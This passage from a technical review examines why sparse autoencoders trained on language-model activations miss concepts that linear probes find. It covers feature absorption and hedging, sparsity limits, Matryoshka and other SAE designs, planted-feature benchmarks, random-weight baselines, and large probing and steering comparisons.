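SAEs trained on data like this do absorb features. Chanin and colleagues generated activations from four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, an SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general feature did not activate in the shared cases, though the SAE still recovered the two unrelated features. The same happened in an SAE that limits the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty, because absorption frees a place for another latent. The effect was weaker when the link was looser. When the specific feature occurred without the general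 one 5% of the time, the general latent still activated in the shared cases, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

### First letters in real models

To test for absorption in real models, the same team used the first letter of a token, a concept with no doubtful cases. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to give, as in "dog has the first letter:". Gemma-2-2B does this well. The team recorded its activations at the new word, trained linear probes for the letters on 80% of the words, and kept the rest for testing. For each letter, they then found the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe and measured how well it classified the same words. They tested all the SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, as well as SAEs they trained on two small models, Qwen2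 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

No Gemma Scope SAE matched the probe. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many cases. In SAEs with many active latents per token, the letter latents caught most cases but had many false positives.

One SAE at layer 3 shows how the misses arise. Its latent for initial *s* had an F1 of 0.81 and was active on most words that start with *s*, but not on "short", which Gemma can spell and the probe classified correctly. A latent for variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT", was active instead. This latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. That is about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the "short" latent was about five times as strongly active, so it contributed about as much of the letter's direction.

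The team checked whether Gemma used this small component. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far Gemma's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the SAE did not itself change the output. Zeroing the "short" latent had an effect of more than 6, while zeroing any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent before repeating the test.

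Gemma's answer depended on the probe's direction, which the probe had learned from many different words. With a cosine similarity of 0.12, that direction made up only about 1.4% of the latent's squared length. If Gemma had no general feature for initial *s* and worked out the letter from the identity of the word, the other 98.6% should have mattered. So for this word, the model had the feature, and the dictionary included part of it in another latent. The evidence comes from prompts that ask about spelling, so it doesn't show how much Gemma uses first letters in ordinary text.

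To count such cases, the team looked for words that the probe got right but that activated none of the letter's latents. These latents included any that split a letter sensibly, such as one for capital *L* and one for lower-case *l*, so that harmless feature splitting would not count. A word counted as absorbed if one other latent overlapped with the probe's direction and had a much larger effect on Gemma's answer than any other latent. Every SAE they tested showed absorption. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, as we would expect from the example, and varied greatly between letters.

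The count is probably too low because it leaves out words where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent is only weakly active. The test also stops working after layer 17, because Gemma then moves the information about the letter from the word's position to the position where it predicts the answer.

Absorption doesn't explain every poor letter latent. It makes a latent active on too few tokens, whereas most of the letter latents that Zhang and colleagues examined were active on too many. Their selection method left out the worst cases of absorption, but something else must have made those latents too broad.

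### Too few latents, or too few active at once

Absorption requires a dictionary with room for both the general feature and the specific one. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes what happens when there isn't. Suppose the dictionary has only one latent for the same two features, $p$ and $c$. If that latent points along $p$, the average squared error is 0.01, all of it from the 1% of tokens where $c$ is active but not reconstructed. Tilting the latent about 6 degrees towards $c$ lowers the average to 0.0089, because it reconstructs "short" much better and other words only slightly worse. The latent for initial *s* then has a little of "short" mixed in.

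They call this feature hedging. It comes from the reconstruction term of the loss, and a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it here because the tilted latent is active on exactly the same tokens as an untilted one. Hedging can also occur when two features are correlated without one implying the other, though a strong L1 penalty can prevent it if the correlation is positive and weak. When the features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other.

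The test for hedging in real models is indirect. The team took a trained SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, its direction should shift as that part moves out. To account for other causes of drift, they gave a copy of the SAE the same extra training without the new latents, and compared the shift with what random directions would produce. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was strongest in dictionaries of up to about 4,000 latents, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In a separate case study, they added one latent, which came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most to it represented "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets.

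Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so no dictionary size avoids both. The team suspects that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs perform worse than supervised classifiers, but their experiments don't test this.

A dictionary can also have enough latents but allow too few of them to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with different limits on the average number of active latents. With a limit of 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. With a limit of 18, it mixed some features but learned many correctly. With a limit of 5, every latent was a mixture.

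They also built the correct dictionary by hand and held it to the same limit of 5. Its average squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. When few latents may be active, blending features that often occur together reduces error because one latent can stand in for several features at once. Training can therefore move an SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. This happened with a limit of 1.8 in a smaller example with two active features on average. When they corrected the limit partway through training, an SAE that began with too high a limit recovered fully, but one that began with too low a limit never did.

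This undermines a common way of choosing between SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against the number of active latents and prefer the SAE with less error at a given number. On the artificial data, researchers using this method would reject the correct dictionary whenever the limit on active latents is too low.

On real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used overlap between the latents' directions as a sign of mixing. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, overlap rose sharply when the number of active latents fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, sparse probes also performed best near that number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, so these results suggest they are too sparse.

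The evidence for a limit of 200 is weaker than the artificial results. At one layer of Gemma, the overlap hardly changes over a wide range above 200, so it is better for ruling out low limits than for picking the best one. In the first-letter study, the best letter latents came from SAEs with 25 to 100 active latents, depending on the letter. A real model may have no single right limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of this in an SAE with 750 active latents, where some latents seemed purer than at 200 and others more mixed. A limit that suits most features could therefore still work badly for the one a researcher is looking for.

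### What nested dictionaries repair

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss to discourage absorption. A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, has to rebuild each activation several times: first with a small group of latents, then with a larger group that includes the small one, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Training minimises the sum of the errors,

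$$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. In the example of "short", suppose the smallest group includes the letter latent but no latent for the word. If the letter latent is active on "short", the group's squared error on that token is 1, because only $c$ is missing. If the letter latent is silent, the error is 2. Absorption now has a cost, which the ordinary loss lacks.

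On artificial data with general features and more specific ones beneath them, an ordinary SAE absorbed the general features, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered them almost exactly. The same fault appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs showed much less absorption than ordinary ones and did better at sparse probing and at removing a chosen concept from the model. Their reconstructions were slightly worse, and they took somewhat longer to train.

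A less visible drawback is that the inner groups are small dictionaries, which are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues therefore describe Matryoshka SAEs as trading absorption for hedging. Absorption subtracts some of the specific feature from the general latent's encoder and hedging adds some, so they tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. In a toy example with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 recovered the features almost perfectly. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs with reduced weights beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, including sparse probing, but the team doesn't expect any single set of weights to suit every latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs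 or sparsity levels.

If a missing concept gains its own latent when researchers switch to a Matryoshka SAE, the model may not have had the feature all along, even though only the dictionary has changed. A small group of latents can lower its error by blending several narrow features that often occur together, and the blend might look just like the human concept even if the model never combines those features. A loss that rewards general latents will tend to produce them, so their appearance is weaker evidence about the model than their usefulness might suggest.

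### Concepts with the wrong shape

So far, every feature has had a single straight direction. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ask what SAEs do with concepts of other shapes. Each latent is active in some region of activation space, and the encoder's design determines which regions are possible. In ReLU SAEs and in JumpReLU SAEs, which set values below a learned threshold to zero, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. In a TopK SAE, only a fixed number of latents, those with the largest values, are active for each input, which gives the latents regions shaped like bundles of pyramids. These regions suit concepts that lie at different angles from one another, but fixing the number of active latents also assumes that all concepts occupy the same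 number of dimensions.

Real concepts can break either assumption. Some may differ only in magnitude along a shared direction, and some need more dimensions than others. Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data, activations from real models, and large natural datasets, and found that the SAEs systematically missed concepts that did not fit their design. SpaDE, a new SAE that allows for both kinds of concept, found concepts that the others had missed.

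Flat decision boundaries can't explain a recall failure in a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary, because the linear probe that reveals the failure also has a flat boundary. In a TopK SAE, the fixed number of latents that can be active on each input could still cause the failure. The latents a researcher sees depend on the encoder as well as the model, so a concept's absence from one kind of SAE is weak evidence about the model until the researcher has tried another kind.

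Continuous concepts are a harder case. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from Llama-3.1-8B for text that varied in one respect, such as temperature, age, colour or day of the week. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually. The model therefore seems to use the curve, not only the named points on it.

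An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture and tiling. In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold, and their values change smoothly across it. In tiling, each latent covers one patch, so different latents are active in different places. In artificial data with 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, capture was best when about four latents could be active at once. When many were active, the result was what Bhalla and colleagues call dilution, in which many overlapping latents cover the manifold but no small group accounts for it.

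Five kinds of SAE trained on Llama, including Matryoshka SAEs, showed dilution. Reconstruction kept improving as latents were added, long after they outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupies. Most SAEs represented years with some latents for the final digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. For days of the week, the latents were selective for individual days.

The result for days complicates the usual practice of judging a dictionary by how well its latents match human concepts. If the model's own variable is a position on the weekly cycle, then a dictionary with a latent for Wednesday has broken that variable into pieces. A researcher with labelled examples of Wednesdays would still report a success, because the latent matches the human concept very well. This test can therefore mislead in either direction, by hiding a distortion or by suggesting one that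 isn't there.

These experiments also support Alex Gibson's idea that SAEs cut continuous information into groups, at least for quantities such as years and temperatures. They don't test whether models also store the general character of a passage continuously.

Bhalla and colleagues think SAEs can still be useful despite tiling. If an SAE reconstructs activations well, its latents must together preserve the shape of the manifold, even though no single latent reveals it. They tried to recover the shapes by grouping latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. Without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific text. Similarity between the latents' directions was a poor guide to the groups. They call this kind of recovery a workaround, because latents that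 take part in several manifolds blur the groups.

They also argue that many earlier disappointments with SAEs, such as unreliable steering with single latents, come from reading latents one at a time when the concept is spread over a group. This is close to the mismatch view because it attributes the failures to what people look for. But it still implies that the model has one variable where the dictionary has many latents, which is the distortion view.

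### The mismatch view's reply

A defender of the mismatch view can accept all these results. They show that distortion can happen and does happen to some concepts, but not that it explains any particular absence. The proofs establish what training does to a given set of features, but the two sides disagree about whether harmful intent is one of Gemma's features. The clearest cases in real models, where researchers could show that the model uses the variable, involve first letters, dates and temperatures, which are much simpler than a person's intentions.

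First letters are also unusually prone to absorption because "short" always starts with *s*, whereas a request about weapons is only sometimes harmful. In the toy experiment where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent kept two-thirds of its normal value when both features occurred. That would still rank those cases above ones where the concept is absent. If Gemma has a feature for harmful intent, absorption might damage it less than it damages a first-letter feature. This argument doesn't rule out hedging or excessive sparsity, which can occur when features are merely correlated.

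Finding parts of the probe's direction in narrow latents is also not enough to identify absorption. Suppose Gemma has thirty narrow features related to harm, all at right angles to each other, and no feature for harmful intent. A probe that weights them equally has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.18, with each of them. That is more than the 0.12 that Chanin and colleagues found for "short", even though the dictionary in this example has absorbed nothing. Their argument for absorption also relies on their finding that Gemma's answer depended on the shared direction and not on the rest of the latent. The harmful-intent experiment did not include an equivalent test.

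The reply creates a problem for the mismatch view, however. If SAEs can lose features under such ordinary conditions, the lack of a latent for harmful intent is poor evidence that Gemma lacks the feature. How much a missing latent should count as evidence depends on how often SAEs recover features known to be present, which researchers can measure by planting features.

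## Experiments with planted features, random baselines and repeated training

To plant features, researchers choose a set of directions, decide how often each should be active, and add up the active ones to make artificial activations. They then train an SAE on these activations and check which directions it finds. If the SAE misses one, the choice of concept can't be at fault, because every planted direction is a feature by construction.

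### How many planted features SAEs recover

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, represented 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The features were independent, so absorption offered no training advantage. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the planted features, but nobody training an SAE on a real model would know these numbers.

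When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Matryoshka, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. In the BatchTopK dictionary, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. BatchTopK applies its limit across a batch of activations, so some can use more latents than others. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit makes training less likely to find other ways of reconstructing the same activations.

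In a more realistic version, some features were active on 6% of the activations and others on only three in a million. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7–9%, while explained variance was about 71%. The SAEs found almost only the most common features. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so a dictionary can miss more than 90% of the features and still reconstruct well. A feature for harmful intent would rarely be active in ordinary pretraining text, so an SAE is likely to miss it. But rarity can't fully explain the gap for Gemma, because further training on chats closed only about half of it.

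A case also counts as a recall failure only if a probe succeeds. A probe would struggle on these activations because, with 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the other features add noise nearly half as large as the feature being read.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses synthetic data that more closely resemble the harmful-intent case. The data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Some features are correlated, and many form trees in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. Probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average AUROC of 0.9999 and an average F1 of 0.974. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 of the SAEs, at about 0.88. Even this comparison favors the SAEs, because each latent was scored as a detector for whichever feature it matched best, so a feature with no matching latent did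 not lower the average.

This is good evidence that the distortion view describes something real, since probes beat latents on features that are known to exist. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the fault lies in how SAEs are designed and trained, not in the assumption that models represent features as directions. However, they deliberately gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents, reasoning that real dictionaries always have fewer latents than the model has features. Some of the gap between probes and latents probably comes from hedging, and the experiment doesn't show how much would remain if the dictionary had enough latents for every feature.

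Matching Pursuit SAEs use a more powerful encoder that chooses active latents one at a time, each time taking the latent that best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. They had the best reconstructions but poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features more tightly, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but their latents got worse, apparently because the search exploited accidental overlaps between directions. Even if a concept is missing because the encoder is too simple, a more thorough search may not recover it.

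Recovery also depends heavily on training settings. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that a new training method recovers every feature when the data meet certain conditions. The method adjusts each latent's bias to control how often the latent is active. Lamsiyah and colleagues report the team's synthetic experiment with 128 features, which counted a feature as recovered at an alignment of 0.9. The practical version of the method recovered all the features when its target frequencies covered the right range, but only five (3.9%) when they did not. A TopK SAE recovered 126 features (98.4%) with *K* set to 20 and 30 features (23.4%) with *K* set to 50.

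Even the ranking of designs differed between studies. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on the SynthSAEBench data, using their own settings. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features worst, though they had done best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests.

These rates show how much a missing latent should count as evidence. Suppose we initially think a model is equally likely to have or lack a feature for some concept, and that a dictionary recovers a share *r* of the model's features and never has a clean latent for a concept the model lacks. If we then find no latent, the chance that the model has the feature is (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*).

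| Synthetic experiment | Features recovered | Chance that the model has the feature, given no latent |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, equally common features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| TopK, 128 features, *K* = 20 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| TopK, widely varying frequencies | 43% | 36% |
| TopK, 128 features, *K* = 50 | 23.4% | 43% |
| Other designs, widely varying frequencies | about 8% | 48% |

A missing latent nearly proves the mismatch view for that concept in the top rows, but barely changes the view's probability from 50% in the bottom row. Nobody knows which row is closest to Gemma.

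All these experiments assume that features are sparse and that each has a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails under these ideal conditions has little chance of working on a real model. That is reasonable, but artificial data can be harder than real activations in some respects, for example if its features are packed more tightly. Success on artificial data may not carry over to real models either. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK had an advantage on their artificial data but not in their tests on Gemma, and they now attribute that advantage to the simplified setup.

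### Models trained on games and formal languages

Models trained on small tasks with strict rules offer a compromise, because the model learns its own variables but researchers can guess from the rules what they should be. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues studied dictionaries for models trained on chess and Othello games, where researchers can list likely variables from the board, such as whether there is a knight on f3. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in a trained chess model than in one with random weights, so at least some of the latents depended on what the model had learned.

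Menon and colleagues used formal languages, whose strings follow an explicit grammar. Korznikov and colleagues cite that work as evidence that SAEs do not faithfully represent a model's computations, which favours the distortion view.

People still decide which variables go on the list. An Othello model may track whether a piece is "mine or theirs" instead of black or white, and a dictionary that recovered this variable perfectly would do badly on a list of black and white pieces. Low coverage could therefore result from a fault in either the dictionary or the concepts on the list. High coverage is more informative, because it requires the model to have roughly the expected variables and the dictionary to find them.

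### SAEs with random parts

A latent that people can name may not match a feature, meaning a variable the model itself uses. Imagine a network that converts a request for an animal into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, which its later layers use to draw the animal. Those layers have no variable for giraffes. But if many people ask for giraffes, the activations for those requests will form a cluster, and an SAE could easily give that cluster a latent.

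Language models suit SAEs better than this network does, because they handle a huge number of tasks but only a few at once. Some latents in SAEs trained on language models could still arise in the same way. Researchers can investigate this by preventing part of the SAE from learning and checking whether its scores fall.

Korznikov and colleagues did this with SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

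- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, but the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the latents' thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives average results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

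| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probe accuracy, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probe accuracy, five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Editing score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The team also measured interpretability automatically by having a language model describe each latent and checking how well the description predicted which texts would activate it. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 on average and soft-frozen ones 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on such tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

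The restricted SAEs come surprisingly close to the fully trained SAE, but the team's word "match" is too strong. In all 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance. It was also significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20. No restricted version does as well as the trained one on every measure. The soft-frozen SAE in the table, for example, equals it at editing but is 13 points worse at five-latent probing.

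The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within the range allowed to any latent, but a latent can still move towards a feature outside its range. For example, it can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 would reflect a great deal of learning. In the first-letter study, a similarity of only 0.12 was enough for one latent to determine Gemma's answer. The soft-frozen SAE's encoder also learns freely.

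The frozen encoder's latents respond to random directions, and only their thresholds are adjusted. Even so, the best single latent predicts a concept with an accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Among more than 70,000 random directions, a few will align with almost any label. A latent that predicts a concept moderately well is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has found a feature.

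Another safeguard is to test the benchmarks on dictionaries of known quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes SAEs with randomised weights or shuffled directions, and a perfect dictionary built from planted features.

The restricted SAEs undermine a possible argument for the mismatch view, that a dictionary full of latents people can name must match the model's own categories. However, they don't show that trained SAEs distort a model's features.

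### SAEs for untrained models

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on models from Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. The team used a language model to describe 100 latents from each SAE, then measured how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activated those latents.

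In many settings, latents from random models scored about as well as latents from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. So a consistent vector for each token seems to be enough to produce latents that score well, even when the model has learned nothing.

An earlier, informal test on Pythia-70m had given the opposite impression. Researchers trained SAEs on its MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, before and after randomising the model's weights. The latents from the trained network looked much better. Most latents from the random network were active on more than 10% of tokens, with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single token, such as "man". When the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else, the most interesting latents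 responded to a few related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

Both results can be right. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for small random models such as Pythia-70m, with a narrower gap at 6.9 billion parameters. Their SAEs allowed only 32 active latents per token out of tens of thousands, so most latents could not have been active on a tenth of all tokens. They also took activations from the residual stream, which carries the token's embedding forward directly because each layer adds its output to a running total.

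The two tests also had different standards for a good latent. A latent for the word "man" gets an excellent automatic score because its description is easy to apply, but it will disappoint someone looking for abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Latents from random models were mostly active on one token or a few at every layer, while in trained models the activity was more widely spread in later layers. In both the formal and informal tests, the understandable latents in a random network were mostly about individual words.

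This may also explain why random weights worsened the results more in the chess experiment. Heap and colleagues suggest that rare words in language often correspond to distinct meanings, so an SAE can find nameable latents in the input alone. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, so an SAE has less to find unless the model has learned the game.

The mismatch view is compatible with these results. As Heap and colleagues point out, a random network still does some simple computation, such as passing on the structure of its input, and its SAE may capture that accurately. But then we can't infer from a high score that a latent reflects something the model learned. An unfamiliar latent is more likely to reflect something learned when it responds to many different words with a shared meaning, and when SAEs trained on a randomised copy of the model have no similar latent.

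### Training the same dictionary again

If SAEs recovered a model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of about 32,000 latents met this standard. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

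The unshared latents often had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. A single training run can therefore miss many concepts that people could name, and another run may find them.

Perhaps the model has more features than the dictionary has latents, and each run finds a different selection. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs. If every feature were equally likely to be selected, a latent with a 42% chance of appearing in any other run would have only about a 1% chance of being absent from all eight others, but about 35% of latents appeared in just one run. So either the model has a very large number of features that any one run is unlikely to find, or many latents are arbitrary ways of dividing up the activations.

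Paulo and Belrose lean towards treating an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. This is a problem for the mismatch view, which depends on the latents following the model's own categories. The shared latents are better candidates for such categories. The 30% and 42% figures don't apply to every SAE, however. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents recurred. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

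However, consistency across training runs does not show that a dictionary is accurate. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the starting weights, so every run could absorb the same feature. SAEs can also agree because their starting weights were similar. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs began from the same random seed, so similarities between them are weaker evidence than similarities between independent runs.

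Changing the size of the dictionary also changes which latents it learns. Paulo and Belrose describe work by Leask and colleagues in which a second SAE broke the latents of an existing one into more specific parts. Because of feature splitting, a researcher might also find a fairly clean latent for a concept at one dictionary size and only fragments of it at another, even though the model is the same. This could happen because the model has a hierarchy of real features and each dictionary size picks out a different level, or because larger dictionaries cut a continuous variable into finer pieces.

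## Which human concepts go missing in large comparisons

Harmful intent is a single concept, and its absence fits both views. A pattern across many concepts would be more informative. We would suspect the dictionary if the missing concepts were mostly clear-cut ones that the model must be using, and the choice of concept if they were mostly categories that people disagree about. Two large comparisons from early 2025 come closest to providing such a pattern, although both teams set out to measure how useful SAEs are, not to explain why they miss concepts.

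### Probing for 113 concepts

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some concern plain content, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, while others need judgement or reasoning, such as whether one sentence follows from another. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 activations on the last token of each text and used them to train five kinds of baseline classifier: linear probes, linear probes on compressed activations, nearest-neighbour classifiers, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They compared these baselines with k-sparse probes that used 16 or 128 latents from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents.

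The team simulated a practitioner who picks the method that scores best on validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options raised the chosen method's score on test data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

They had expected SAEs to help most when the data were poor, so they tried four harder conditions. They cut the training examples to as few as two, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, flipped up to half the training labels at random, and tested on altered text, such as translations. On average, SAE probes gave no advantage in any of these conditions. The first three conditions gave the same result on Llama-3.1-8B.

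Dictionaries with a million latents did no better than those with 16,000, so a lack of room for rare concepts can't explain much of the gap on these tasks, unless extra absorption in the wider dictionaries cancelled the benefit. Dictionaries with more active latents per token did do better, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence that many public SAEs are too sparse. The team also compared eight SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, from the original 2023 ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs. The newer designs did slightly better, but not significantly. If absorption caused most of the gap, Matryoshka SAEs should have had a clearer advantage, because they were designed to prevent it.

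Some concepts seemed to be missing because the probe looked at the wrong token. On headlines about Iran, a linear probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.991, while a probe on one dictionary's latents scored 0.892. Taking each latent's maximum over all the tokens raised that score to 0.997. The dictionary had suitable latents, but they were active on earlier words. Across the 46 tasks with reported results, this change raised the number of wins for SAE probes from one to nine, but the number fell to four against a baseline that could also use every token.

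A concept can also look present when it is only partly there. The best latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations, because it was not active on the French phrase. To test whether irrelevant latents caused such drops, the team had one language model describe the top eight latents for a task and another rank them by relevance, which is close to the experiment Sam Marks had called fair. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question, recovering little of the drop caused by changing the text. For "living room", the latent ranked last, which was supposedly about laboratory equipment, did best on the French text.

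### Concepts taken from the dictionary

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took its concepts from a public list of automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, sampling 500 at each of four layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Every concept therefore had a latent that supposedly matched it. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and *AxBench* compared ways of detecting the concept and of steering, which means changing activations so that the model brings the concept into its answers. Another language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the instruction and use of the concept. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one bad rating lowers it sharply.

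| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Many of these concepts appear to be missing from the dictionaries when latents are chosen by their descriptions, but mostly because the descriptions are wrong. Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the linear probe. This result is weaker support for the dictionaries than it looks, however, because simple word counts did about as well as the best latent. Wu and colleagues note that the descriptions are skewed towards individual words and miss more abstract concepts, which may be harder to find.

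Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) later improved the steering results by choosing latents more carefully. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, they distinguish input latents, which respond to particular words, from output latents, which make the model more likely to produce particular words. To find output latents, they turned up one latent at a time on a neutral prompt and checked whether the words that its direction should promote became more likely. Few latents scored highly in both roles. One latent made the model write fluently about hair, but the tokens that activated it most strongly were not forms of the word "hair", so a detection test would overlook it. A model might have separate variables for reading about hair and for being about to mention it, even though people have a single concept of hair.

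When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with high output scores, the average steering score reached 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. The filter accounts for only part of this improvement, because Arad and colleagues' rerun without it already gave 0.293 and 0.387. The filter discards latents that steer badly, apparently along with the concepts paired with them, so the higher averages probably cover fewer concepts.

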